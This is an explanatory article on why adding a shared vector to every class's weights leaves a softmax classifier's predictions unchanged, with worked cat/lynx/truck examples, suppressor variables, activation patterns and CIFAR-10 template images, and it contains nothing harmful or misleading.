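# Softmax shift invariance and what a single class weight vector can tell you

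## Why a shared vector drops out of a softmax classifier

A softmax classifier is a statistical model that assigns an input a probability for each class in a fixed list. Statisticians call it multinomial logistic regression and use it, for instance, to predict which of several diseases a patient has from test results. It is also the usual last layer of a neural network that labels images. The classifier has a list of weights for each class, with one weight per input feature. Positive weights raise the class's score and negative weights lower it, so people often read the list as a description of the class. For example, they print the weights for the digit 3 as an image and expect it to show how the model represents a 3.

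Adding the same vector to the weights of every class doesn't change any of the probabilities, so infinitely many weight vectors for the digit 3 are compatible with exactly the same predictions. The weights of a class therefore have meaning only relative to the weights of the other classes.

### The model

Write the input as x, a list of D numbers called features: pixel brightnesses, word counts, test results. Each of the K classes has a class weight vector w_k, also with D entries, and a single number b_k, its bias. The logit of class k is its raw score,

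z_k = w_k·x + b_k,

where the dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. Because of that division, the classes "compete with each other" (*Softmax regression*, a University of Edinburgh course note). Class k's large weight on a feature does not necessarily favour that class, since another class may have a larger weight on the same feature.

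A deep image classifier can be split into a feature extractor, a layer of weights and biases, and a softmax, as Mao, Tan and colleagues (2020) do in *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?*. The weight layer does to the extractor's output what a plain softmax classifier does to raw pixels, so everything below also holds when x is that output. Each weight then applies to a learned feature, which may have no name, instead of an identifiable pixel.

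### The invariance

Add a shared vector v to every class weight vector. Two lines show what happens:

(w_k + v)·x + b_k = z_k + v·x

exp(z_k + v·x) / Σ_j exp(z_j + v·x) = exp(v·x) exp(z_k) / (exp(v·x) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_k

Because v·x depends on the input but not on the class, exp(v·x) is a common factor in every term and cancels. A constant added to all the biases cancels in the same way. Each of the D entries of v can take any value.

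Adding amounts to the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged only if every logit gets the same amount. If adding c_k to each logit k changes no probability, then exp(c_k) must equal the new normalising sum divided by the old one. That ratio is the same for every class, so all the c_k are equal. Mao and colleagues prove this and apply it to training, where fitting an example's class probabilities determines the network's logits only up to a constant added to all of them. That constant can differ between two examples of the same class.

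Raw logits are safe for comparing two classes on one photograph, but not for comparing class k's logit across photographs, because v·x differs between them. The choice of v can therefore change the order of a list of a class's "most typical" pictures ranked by logit.

The weights have the same asymmetry. In a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature, each row is a class weight vector. Adding a shared vector to every row adds the same constant to every entry in a column, though the constant can differ between columns. This preserves the order of the classes and the gaps between them within each column, but it can change anything about a single row, including the signs of its entries and which entry is largest.

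### The converse

It remains possible that some cleverer change to the weights also goes unnoticed. The log-odds of two classes rule this out, given enough variety in the inputs. Dividing p_k by p_j removes the normalising sum, which leaves

log(p_k / p_j) = (w_k − w_j)·x + (b_k − b_j).

The probabilities therefore reveal the pairwise difference w_k − w_j, and reveal it only through its product with actual inputs. Set the biases aside for a moment and take a second classifier, with weights u_k, that gives the same probabilities as the first on some set of inputs. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so (u_k − u_j)·x = (w_k − w_j)·x for every input in the set. Rearranged, this is

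[(u_k − w_k) − (u_j − w_j)]·x = 0.

If the inputs span the feature space, meaning that weighted sums of them can produce any vector in it, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The bracket must then be zero, so u_k − w_k is the same vector v for every class. Zhou and Klindt (2026) use this log-ratio step and spanning condition in *Complete or Sparse* to work out when a trained network must recover the variables behind its data.

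Biases make the condition slightly stricter. A bias is a weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, so the inputs must span the space that includes this feature. Word shares that always sum to one don't meet this condition, even when they span the original space. With such inputs, raising every weight of a single class by 5 and lowering its bias by 5 changes no probabilities.

When the inputs do not span the space, each class gains a freedom of its own. The second classifier can then have weights

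u_k = w_k + v + n_k,

where n_k is any vector perpendicular to all the inputs, and a different one for each class. A corner pixel that is black in every image of a data set is the simplest case, since its weight always multiplies zero. If the inputs span only r of the D dimensions, the number of free directions rises from D to D + (K − 1)(D − r). For ten classes and 784 pixels, with images that span 700 dimensions, that is 1,540 free directions in place of 784.

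Adding the shared vector to every class's weights never changes the softmax output, whereas adding n_k to class k's weights leaves it unchanged only if new inputs vary in the same directions as the old ones. Two classifiers that agreed on all the earlier images would give different outputs for an image with a bright corner. So even the difference between two classes' weight vectors is reliable only in directions in which the data vary.

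### When the features may change as well

So far the features have stayed fixed, but a separate ambiguity appears when comparing two networks that may represent the same input differently, as Lee and Kondor (2026) do in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every w_k by A w_k and multiply the features by the transposed inverse of A. The two changes cancel in the dot product, so every logit stays the same. Lee and Kondor prove that if two softmax heads give equal probabilities, and the features and the weight differences of both heads span the space, then exactly one matrix A and one shared vector transform the first head into the second.

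They also checked the forward direction numerically, with 10 classes, 32 dimensions and 1,000 random hidden states. Across 100 random combinations of matrix and shared vector, the largest change in any probability was 3.43×10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Because the weights were random, this check tests the algebra but not which shared vector a trained network ends up with.

Adding the shared vector v leaves the pairwise difference w_k − w_j unchanged, but the matrix turns it into A(w_k − w_j). How much this matters when reading weights depends on the features. Pixels and word counts have fixed meanings, so nobody would replace them with arbitrary mixtures. In a hidden layer, an analyst can still hold one trained network's features fixed, and then v is the only remaining ambiguity. Lee and Kondor object that fixing the network does not make its coordinates part of the information it represents.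 That is a fair objection to treating single hidden features as meaningful units, but it doesn't affect the score (w_k − w_j)·x, because the matrix cancels there.

Some conditions also remove most of the ambiguity. Zhou and Klindt prove that the network's features match the true underlying variables, up to reordering and rescaling, when activations cannot be negative, the layer has exactly as many units as there are variables, and training penalizes large activations. The proof assumes a particular kind of sparse data and perfect training, so it shows that hidden features can have a natural identity, but not that they do in ordinary networks.

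### Two classes, and the average over many

With two classes the softmax collapses to a familiar formula. Dividing the numerator and denominator of p_1 by exp(z_1) gives

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(w_1 − w_2)·x + b_1 − b_2])).

This is ordinary logistic regression with the single weight vector w_1 − w_2. Two separate vectors are unnecessary, so the University of Edinburgh note describes them as redundant parameters.

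Looking at one class's weight vector on its own can be misleading. Suppose a program sorts mail into work and private by counting the words "report" and "dinner". Its weights are (3, 1) for work and (1, 2) for private, with no biases. A message containing each word once has logits 4 and 3, and a probability of 0.73 of being work. Adding (−3, −3) to both vectors changes the weights to (0, −2) for work and (−2, −1) for private. The logits become −2 and −3, but the probability is still 0.73. The private weight for "dinner" has changed from 2 to −1, yet an extra "dinner" still makes private more likely, because the difference between the vectors, work minus private, is still (2, −1).

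With K classes there are many differences, and the mean-centered weight vector condenses them. Let m be the average of all K class weight vectors. Then

w_k − m = (1/K) Σ_j (w_k − w_j).

In the sum on the right, w_k appears K times, so dividing by K gives w_k minus the average m. The mean-centered vector is thus the average of the K differences between class k and every class in the label set, including class k itself, which contributes zero. A shared vector shifts w_k and m equally, so it drops out of their difference. In the mail example, the centered vector for work is (1, −0.5), half the pairwise difference.

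The corresponding centered logit equals log p_k minus the average of log p_j over all classes. Centering is only one way to choose among the many weight matrices that give the same predictions (fixing a reference class at zero is another), but it has a technical advantage that Zhou and Klindt rely on. The rank of a centered matrix, the number of independent directions among its rows, equals the number of independent directions among the pairwise differences. Without centering, the rank can be too high. For example, the mail weights (3, 1) and (1, 2) have rank two, although a single direction is enough to classify every message.

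Averaging can also obscure differences between individual classes. In a label set of 1,000 classes, the difference between one breed of dog and its closest look-alike enters the centered vector with a weight of one thousandth. The centered vector also depends on the other classes in the label set, because removing some of them changes m even if w_k stays the same.

### Softmax against sigmoid outputs

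A sigmoid head scores each class with its own yes-or-no probability,

q_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)),

and no common sum connects the classes. An input can be probably a dog and probably also a pet. Taking the log-odds of class k against "not k" gives back w_k·x + b_k itself, with no second class to subtract. If the inputs span the space, bias feature included, the predictions fix each w_k completely. Use the mail weights in a sigmoid head, and the message with one "report" and one "dinner" is work with probability 0.98 and private with probability 0.95. After the shift by (−3, −3) those figures fall to 0.12 and 0.05.

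The loss functions used in training show the same contrast, as *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) describes. Softmax training pushes the logit of the correct class above the other logits, whatever their values, while sigmoid training pushes it above zero and the others below zero. The paper analyses an idealised network with equally many examples per class, features free to take any value, and a penalty on large weights and features. If the biases are not penalised, adding the same constant to every bias keeps the softmax loss at its minimum, whereas the sigmoid loss has just one best value for the biases.

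A class's sigmoid weights depend on which other classes supplied the "no" examples, even in the same idealised network, where those weights are fully determined. Li and colleagues prove that both losses lead to the same geometry in this network, with weight vectors of equal length that point as far away from one another as possible. These vectors sum to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others.

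### Two ways to read a class weight vector

In the detector reading, w_k lists the features that count for and against class k, regardless of the other classes. In the discriminator reading, it lists the features that separate class k from the other classes in the label set. People easily switch from one reading to the other because both are based on the same vector.

A softmax classifier's predictions don't support the detector reading. That reading depends on the signs and sizes of the entries in w_k, and adding a suitable v to every class's weight vector can set those entries to anything without changing the predictions. For example, v = −w_k gives class k a weight of zero on every feature. The predictions support the discriminator reading only after subtracting from w_k either the weight vector of one named rival class or the average weight vector over all classes.

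Which subtraction is right depends on the question. The rate at which log p_k changes as the features change is

w_k − Σ_j p_j w_j,

the class weight vector minus an average in which each class counts according to its current probability. A shared vector cancels here too. On an input where nearly all the probability lies with class k and one confusable class j, a class that shares most of its features with k, the expression is close to p_j(w_k − w_j). The features that matter on that input are those that tell the two apart, and the mean-centered vector, which counts every class equally, may give some of them the opposite sign.

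Adding the same vector to every row of a trained network's weight matrix leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so no test of the model's predictions can show that the row for class k describes class k. The starting values and the training procedure do produce one definite matrix, but a defender of the detector reading would have to rely on how training determined the shared vector in that matrix.

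## A three-class example and three sources of negative weights

A small example shows how much one class's weights can change without changing the predictions. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cat, lynx (a wild cat with long ear tufts) and truck using three measurements: fur, wheels and ear tufts. The average cat scores (2, 0, 0), the average lynx (2, 0, 2) and the average truck (0, 2, 0). Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The three classes are equally common.

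### Weights from class means

Nobody needs to train a classifier on data like these, because the best weights follow from Bayes' rule. Let μ_k be the mean of class k, π_k the share of pictures that belong to it, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. If all classes share the same Σ, the log-probability of class k for input x is, up to an amount common to all classes,

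−½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k) + log π_k.

Multiplying out the bracket produces the term −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which does not contain k. Murphy (2024), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis*, drops it as an irrelevant constant, and the softmax cancels it for the same reason that it cancels v·x. The remaining terms are linear in x, with

w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k.

The scikit-learn documentation page *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* gives the same two formulas for the classifier's coefficients and intercepts.

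In the example, Σ is the identity matrix, so each class weight vector equals the class mean. The biases are −2 for cat, −4 for lynx and −2 for truck, omitting the log π_k that all three share. A picture that matches the average cat, (2, 0, 0), has logits 2, 0 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which gives probabilities of about 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for lynx and 0.02 for truck.

Subtracting either the average of the three weight vectors or the lynx vector from every class's weight vector gives another classifier with exactly the same predictions. The cat vector therefore changes without affecting the predictions, even though the original, (2, 0, 0), is the average cat and looks like an ideal case for the detector reading. The table keeps the biases at −2, −4 and −2 for all three classifiers.

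| Version | Cat | Lynx | Truck | Logits for (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | 2, 0, −2 |
| Mean-centered | (2/3, −2/3, −2/3) | (2/3, −2/3, 4/3) | (−4/3, 4/3, −2/3) | −2/3, −8/3, −14/3 |
| Relative to lynx | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 0) | (−2, 2, −2) | −2, −4, −6 |

In every row the cat logit is 2 above the lynx logit and 4 above the truck logit, so the probabilities remain 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The cat's fur weight falls from 2 to 0, and its tuft weight from 0 to −2. Fur doesn't affect the model's choice between a cat and a lynx, but it does affect the choice between a cat and a truck, for which the weights are (2, −2, 0) in all three versions. Someone who saw only the last version, where the cat's fur weight is 0, might wrongly conclude that the model ignores fur when it recognises cats.

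Even the "as fitted" row depends on where each feature has its zero. Many analysts subtract each feature's average before fitting. Here the averages are (4/3, 2/3, 2/3). With these subtracted from every class mean, the formula gives (2/3, −2/3, −2/3) for cat, although nobody has centered the weights. In general, moving the zero point by a vector c subtracts the same vector, Σ⁻¹c, from every class's weights.

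Murphy points out that logistic regression estimates its weights directly from the labels, without modelling how the pictures of each class are distributed, and in general can produce a different classifier. With plenty of pictures from the distributions in the example, both methods would give the same pairwise differences, but not necessarily the same shared vector.

### Taking the lynx out of the label set

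If we remove the lynx class, the fitted cat and truck vectors are still (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), because the Gaussian formula computes each class's weights from that class's own mean. Their average is (1, 1, 0), so the mean-centered cat vector changes from (2/3, −2/3, −2/3) to (1, −1, 0). The negative tuft weight becomes zero because the only class with tufts is gone, even though nothing about cats has changed.

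The cat weight vector minus the truck weight vector is (2, −2, 0) both with and without the lynx class. The odds of cat against truck for the average cat therefore stay at e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The probability of cat rises from 0.87 to 0.98 when lynx is removed only because none of the probability goes to lynx anymore.

Larger label sets can shift the centered weights further. If the cat is among nine equally furry animals and one truck, the average fur weight is 1.8 and the cat's centered fur weight is only 0.2. If the cat is instead among nine vehicles without fur, its centered fur weight is 1.8.

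The cat-minus-truck weights stay exactly the same in this example because the Gaussian model fits the data exactly. A directly trained classifier usually fits real data less well, and its weights are a compromise between all the distinctions it has to make. Retraining it without the lynx class could therefore change the cat-minus-truck weights too. Subtracting one class's weights from another's removes the shared vector, but the difference may still depend on which other classes were included in training.

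### A feature that does not differ between the classes

Pairwise differences can contain another kind of negative weight. For example, we can add a fourth feature, background brightness, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every class. By itself, brightness doesn't help distinguish cats, lynxes and trucks. But within each class it has a correlation of 0.8 with the tuft measurement, perhaps because ears stand out more sharply against a bright sky.

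For tufts and brightness, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

with a semicolon between rows. The lynx mean exceeds the cat mean by 2 on tufts and by 0 on brightness. Multiplying (2, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives the lynx-minus-cat weights: 2/0.36, about 5.56, on tufts and −1.6/0.36, about −4.44, on brightness. No shared vector can remove the second number, since it belongs to a pairwise difference.

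A reader could take −4.44 to mean that lynxes appear in darker pictures. They don't. The two weights together form the score

5.56 × (tufts − 0.8 × brightness),

and 0.8 × brightness is the part of the tuft measurement that brightness predicts. Subtracting it leaves the gap of 2 between lynx and cat untouched but reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6. If the classifier has to tell only cats from lynxes, its error rate falls from about 16% with tufts alone to about 5% with both features. Brightness alone would do no better than a coin toss.

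If a picture has a tuft measurement of 1.2 and average brightness, the lynx has a probability of 0.75 against the cat. If the brightness is 1 instead, the probability is 0.03, because the bright background accounts for most of the measurement.

The effect of changing the brightness depends on what causes the correlation. Suppose a brighter background raises the tuft measurement by 0.8 per unit. Brightening a picture by one unit then adds 0.8 × 5.56 = 4.44 to the score through tufts, and the large negative weight on brightness subtracts 4.44, so the prediction doesn't change. The score would drop only if the brightness feature were increased while the tuft measurement stayed fixed.

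### From weights to activation patterns

Brain researchers found such weights when they trained linear classifiers to tell two mental states apart and mapped the weights onto the head. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, begin with an example of two sensors. One picks up the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first to cancel the heartbeat, with weights (1, −1), so the second sensor gets a negative weight even though it contains none of the signal. In another example, the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the channel whose mean is the same in both classes gets a positive weight twice as large as the informative channel's. Noise suppression can thus produce weights of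 either sign and any size.

Haufe and colleagues call a vector of classifier weights an extraction filter, because it recovers a signal from the data. They contrast it with an activation pattern, which lists how strongly the signal shows up in each feature. For a single score s = w·x, the pattern is

a = Σ_x w / Var(s),

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of Σ_x w is the covariance of one feature with the score, so a feature that does not rise or fall with the score gets zero, whatever its weight. With several scores at once, the formula becomes A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters and Σ_s is the covariance matrix of the scores. Haufe and colleagues prove that this A belongs to the only linear model of the form x = As + noise in which the noise is uncorrelated with the scores.

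If we use the within-class covariance Σ and leave out the scaling, the transform multiplies the lynx-minus-cat weights by Σ. This gives 1 × 5.56 + 0.8 × (−4.44) = 2 on tufts and 0.8 × 5.56 + 1 × (−4.44) = 0 on brightness, which is the difference between the class means. The transform recovers this difference because the weights are Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference, and multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse.

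But the transform does not remove the shared vector. Since Σ(w_k + v) = Σw_k + Σv, a pattern computed from one class's weights also changes with v. In the version with three features and unit covariance, the cat's pattern would be (2, 0, 0) or (0, 0, −2), depending on the row of the table. Analysts with more than two classes should therefore subtract one class's weights from another's before applying the transform.

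They also need to choose the right pictures for the covariance. If they include the trucks when computing Σ_x for lynx minus cat, the pattern before scaling gains entries of 2.47 on fur and −2.47 on wheels, even though cats and lynxes do not differ on either feature. The trucks cause these entries because they have little fur, many wheels and a low lynx-minus-cat score. They can avoid this by using only cat and lynx pictures, or by using the covariance within classes.

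Haufe and colleagues tested filters and patterns on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels each. The class signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor that partly overlapped with it 60%, and random noise the rest. The logistic regression weights were consistently large and mostly negative in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. Penalties raised the correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern from 0.44 to 0.65 when they favoured sparse weights and to 0.76 when they favoured small ones. After the transform, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99.

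In real electrical recordings from the scalp, unlike in the simulation, the true sources are unknown, so Haufe and colleagues checked whether a single source in the brain could have produced each map. For five components of the resting rhythm, the best-fitting source matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with only 0.27 to 0.56. This is indirect evidence that the patterns show where a signal appears.

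For the Gaussian classifier, the pattern is the difference of class means, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, so anyone with labelled data could compute it without a classifier. The pattern therefore describes the data more than the model. Two classifiers with very different weights can have nearly the same pattern, and an engineer still needs the weights to know how editing a feature changes the output.

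The distinction also matters for probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a network's hidden activations to detect a concept. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing the filter direction from the activations disables one detector, while removing the pattern direction removes the linear information. In the cat and lynx data, deleting the filter direction (5.56, −4.44) leaves the class averages different along the remaining direction, so a new classifier could still separate the classes. Deleting the pattern direction, the tuft axis, leaves only brightness, which doesn't separate them.

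### Replies and later tests

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen special cases with weak signals to show how such weights can mislead. They took resting recordings from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient, kept 38 good channels and added an artificial signal to some of them in half of an imaginary experiment. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels carrying it, then trained two kinds of linear classifier. Channels without the signal ranked high mainly when the signal was weak. These false positives rarely made the top ten in most conditions and disappeared when the signal was strong. They concluded that weights can sometimes be trusted as a stand-in for the signal, though they found it hard to say in advance when.

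Their experiment is reassuring about rankings but provides less evidence about negative weights, because they ranked the channels by average absolute weight, which discards the sign. They also did not vary the correlations between channels, and those correlations create suppressing weights. In the Gaussian example, strengthening the signal by raising the tuft difference from 2 to 8 multiplies both weights by four, so the brightness weight stays at −0.8 times the tuft weight. A penalty on large weights moves that ratio closer to zero but leaves more of the noise in the score.

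Statisticians call a feature like brightness a suppressor variable. Under the classical definition in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008), a suppressor has no correlation with the outcome but improves the fit of a regression that includes it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used artificial data with planted suppressors to test methods that assign each input feature an importance for a prediction. Various methods failed to reject the suppressors, though the paper notes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between applications.

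A mathematical analysis in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) separates the methods more sharply. Several gave the suppressor a non-zero importance whenever the features were correlated. The activation pattern gave it exactly zero, as did three other methods, including a version of Shapley values that scores sets of features by how much of the outcome's variance they explain. (Shapley values share out a prediction among its features by averaging over the orders in which they could be added.)

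Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification. They argue that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Otherwise, a doctor may wrongly reject a good model because an irrelevant measurement is highlighted, and an auditor may think a hiring model favours one sex when it uses sex only to remove an irrelevant difference from another measurement.

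Their requirement suits someone who wants to learn about cats and lynxes, but it is too strict for someone who wants to know what the classifier depends on. Replacing every picture's brightness with the average would raise the error rate between cats and lynxes from 5% back to 16%. A deletion test would correctly show that the classifier depends on brightness, but it would be wrong to infer that brightness indicates a lynx. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues similarly argue that deletion tests can't be used to validate importance scores, because a method can score well on them by highlighting suppressors.

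Removing the correlations between features before training can remove a suppressor's influence, but this depends on the method. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several methods on a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. Only partial regression, which keeps the part of each feature that the others can't predict, removed the suppressor's influence. On the cat and lynx data, the standard symmetric method, which multiplies the features by the inverse square root of Σ, still leaves weights of 2.98 and −1.49. Partial regression leaves 5.56 and 0, but the zero now applies to brightness minus 0.8 × tufts instead of brightness itself, and this new feature does differ between the classes.

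Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, add that data alone may not show why a feature has a negative weight. In their example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after breakfast. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best classifier gives glucose a weight of 0.4 and carbohydrates a weight of −0.16. The carbohydrate weight is negative only because a large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading, so it isn't evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

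Comparing the average breakfasts of patients with and without diabetes would expose this suppressor, since the averages are equal. Martin and Haufe warn that looking at one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. Their example, a target that is the product of two independent 0-or-1 variables, doesn't quite show this, because a 1 in either variable still raises the chance that the product is 1. With values of −1 and 1, neither variable alone predicts the product, but together they determine it. A linear score cannot use such a product unless the product is itself a feature, so the warning applies mostly to the layers beneath a softmax.

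### Telling the three sources apart

A negative entry in a class weight vector can come from the convention that fixes the shared vector, from contrast with a confusable class, or from noise suppression. You can distinguish these sources with two comparisons, using the model's full weight matrix and labelled examples.

If class k's weight on a feature is negative but no lower than any other class's weight on that feature, the minus sign comes from the convention. For example, subtracting 3 from every class's fur weight makes the cat's weight −1, but it still equals the lynx's and exceeds the truck's by 2.

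If class k's weight on a feature is lower than class j's, comparing the feature's average value in the two classes can help explain why. A lower average in class k suggests contrast, meaning that the feature is evidence for class j, while an equal average suggests noise suppression. Refitting the two-class problem with that feature alone provides a check. In the example, the cat-minus-lynx weight on tufts changes from −5.56 to −2 but stays negative, whereas the lynx-minus-cat weight on brightness goes from −4.44 to 0.

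| Source | Example | Difference in weights | Difference in class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Cat's fur weight after subtracting 3 from every class | 0 against lynx, +2 against truck | 0 against lynx, +2 against truck |
| Contrast with a confusable class | Cat's tuft weight | −5.56 against lynx | −2 |
| Noise suppression | Lynx's brightness weight | −4.44 against cat | 0 |

Contrast and suppression can also act on the same feature. If lynx pictures are brighter than cat pictures by δ on average, the lynx-minus-cat weight on brightness is

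(δ − 0.8 × 2) / 0.36 = 2.78δ − 4.44.

The first term is the feature's own contrast, and the second corrects for noise in the tuft measurement. With δ = 1, lynx pictures are brighter, but the brightness weight is −1.67. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe give the corresponding formula for ordinary regression, where a predictor that correlates positively with the outcome gets a negative coefficient if the other predictor's correlations are strong enough. With more features, entry i of Σ⁻¹(μ_k − μ_j) splits in the same way, into one part from the mean difference on feature i and another from the mean differences on all the other features.

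On real data the averages are never exactly equal, and a classifier trained on few examples has negative weights due to chance alone. An analyst should therefore repeat both comparisons on resampled training sets and act only on signs that persist. A sign that persists may still be due to suppression. In the simulations by Haufe and colleagues, the misleading weights were highly stable from one data set to the next.

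## Pictures of class weights in image classifiers

When the features are pixels, a class weight vector has the same shape as an input and can be displayed as a picture. The usual teaching example is CIFAR-10, a data set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as plane, horse and ship. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A linear classifier for these photographs has a weight matrix with ten rows of 3,072 entries, and each row can be reshaped into a 32 × 32 colour image.

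Stanford University's computer vision course, CS231n, presents these images as templates of the classes. Seoul National University's *First Approaches for Image Classification*, adapted from the Stanford notes, describes the classifier as comparing a photograph with one learned template per class. It also describes the sign of a weight as making the classifier "like or dislike" a colour at a certain position, which is the detector reading. The view is still current. Stanford's April 2026 slides, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), include a "Visual Viewpoint" on the linear classifier.

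### The blue ship, the red car and the two-headed horse

In the pictures that Seoul National University describes, the ship template is mostly blue, the car is red and the horse has a head at each end. The horse has two heads because some horses in the data face left and others face right, and the classifier has only one set of weights for both. Johnson (2019), in *Linear Classifiers*, uses the same horse to teach that a single template can't capture several modes of the data.

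A linear score adds the contribution of each feature separately. Suppose a head on the left adds 1 to the log-odds of horse against deer, and a head on the right also adds 1. An ordinary horse gets 1 whichever way it faces, but a horse with a head on each side gets 2. No weights on these two features can raise the log-odds for either head alone and lower them for both together. This limitation doesn't depend on the shared vector, because the log-odds are linear too.

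It is also one reason such classifiers perform poorly. In *Softmax exercise*, a student's worked copy of the Stanford assignment, the best classifier labelled 35.2% of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

### The case for templates

The form of the logit supports the template view. Ignoring biases, the logit for class k is the inner product w_k·x, so among all images of a given length (the square root of the sum of their squared values), the one that is a positive multiple of w_k gets the highest score for class k.

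Training gives a second reason to expect a resemblance. The assignment adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient is zero, which gives

w_k = (1 / 2λN) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) x_i.

Here N is the number of training images, p_ik is the probability that the model gives class k on image i, and y_ik is 1 if the image belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. Each template is therefore a weighted sum of training images. A horse photograph has weight 1 − p_ik in the horse template, and every other photograph has weight −p_ik. Photographs of deer that the model half mistakes for horses have large negative weights, while photographs of ships that it never confuses with horses have weights near zero.

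If the penalty is so strong that all probabilities stay near one tenth, the sum is close to the average horse photograph minus the average of all photographs, multiplied by a constant. In one of the assignment's runs, the loss levelled off at about 2.06, including the penalty, compared with 2.30 for guessing. That run's templates should therefore look roughly like these differences.

This casts doubt on Seoul National University's reading of the red car template as a hint that CIFAR-10 has more red cars than cars of any other colour. Suppose that 20% of car photographs are red in the middle and 20% are blue there, while 5% of all photographs are red there and 30% are blue. The car template then gains red and loses blue, even though red and blue cars are equally common.

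*Neural Networks Classify through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations* (Seddik and Tamaazousti, 2022) derives a similar relation for the hidden features of deep networks, without a penalty. The paper models the features of each class as Gaussian and leaves out the biases. It also assumes that the class means are equally long and nearly perpendicular, and that the features within a class vary little and almost independently. Under these assumptions, as the number of features grows, each class weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the class mean minus the average of all class means.

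They tested this on four image data sets, including CIFAR-10, using networks with 512 features in the last hidden layer. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was relatively high when the layer used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. It was lower with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and gave the class means a large shared component. Both versions classified 99.6% of the test images of handwritten digits correctly, so a network can be accurate without weights that resemble its class means.

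With tanh, Seddik and Tamaazousti also replaced the trained weights with rescaled centred means, and the accuracy at the end of training matched that of the original weights. This is better evidence than the cosine similarity, because adding a shared vector to the trained weights can raise or lower their similarity to any given mean, but adding one would not change the accuracy after the replacement.

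The result does not carry over directly to pictures of raw pixels. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which violates the assumption about features within a class. Correlations can give a feature a negative weight even if its average is the same in every class, as in the Gaussian formula for cats and lynxes. Even where the result holds, the weights resemble a class mean minus the average of all the class means, so the picture shows the class relative to the others.

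### A face in every template

Adding a 32 × 32 photograph of a face to all ten rows of the weight matrix leaves every probability on every image unchanged, because each class gets the same added vector. But the face then appears in every template, including those for plane, frog and truck. If the face's values span a hundred times the range of the original weights, and all ten pictures use the same brightness scale, each template's own pattern takes up only about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, so a viewer would see ten copies of the same portrait.

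Subtracting the horse template from every row turns the horse's picture a uniform grey and adds a photographic negative of the two-headed horse to each of the other nine pictures. This doesn't change how well the model recognises horses.

Training in the assignment would not produce the face, because the face makes the weights larger without improving any prediction, and the penalty discourages large weights. The face's absence is therefore a result of the penalty and is not evidence about what the model uses to recognise a plane.

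The same problem affects an ordinary reading of the blue ship template. Seoul National University explains the template's positive weights in the blue channel by saying that blue raises the ship's score. But plane photographs often contain sky, so the plane class may have even larger weights on blue, and more blue would then lower the odds of ship against plane. The blue in the ship template can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the blue in the other nine templates.

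### When the highest score means the nearest template

"Template matching" suggests that the model picks the template that the image most resembles. The inner product doesn't measure resemblance in this sense, because doubling all the values in a template doubles its score on every image. An actual distance satisfies

−½‖x − w_k‖² = w_k·x − ½‖w_k‖² − ½‖x‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so the class with the highest logit is the class with the nearest template if

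b_k = −½‖w_k‖²,

give or take a constant common to all classes. A classifier that compares an image with the average image of each class, such as the one in University of British Columbia's *Visual Classification 2*, meets this condition if its weights are the averages themselves. An ordinary softmax classifier learns its biases separately and need not meet it.

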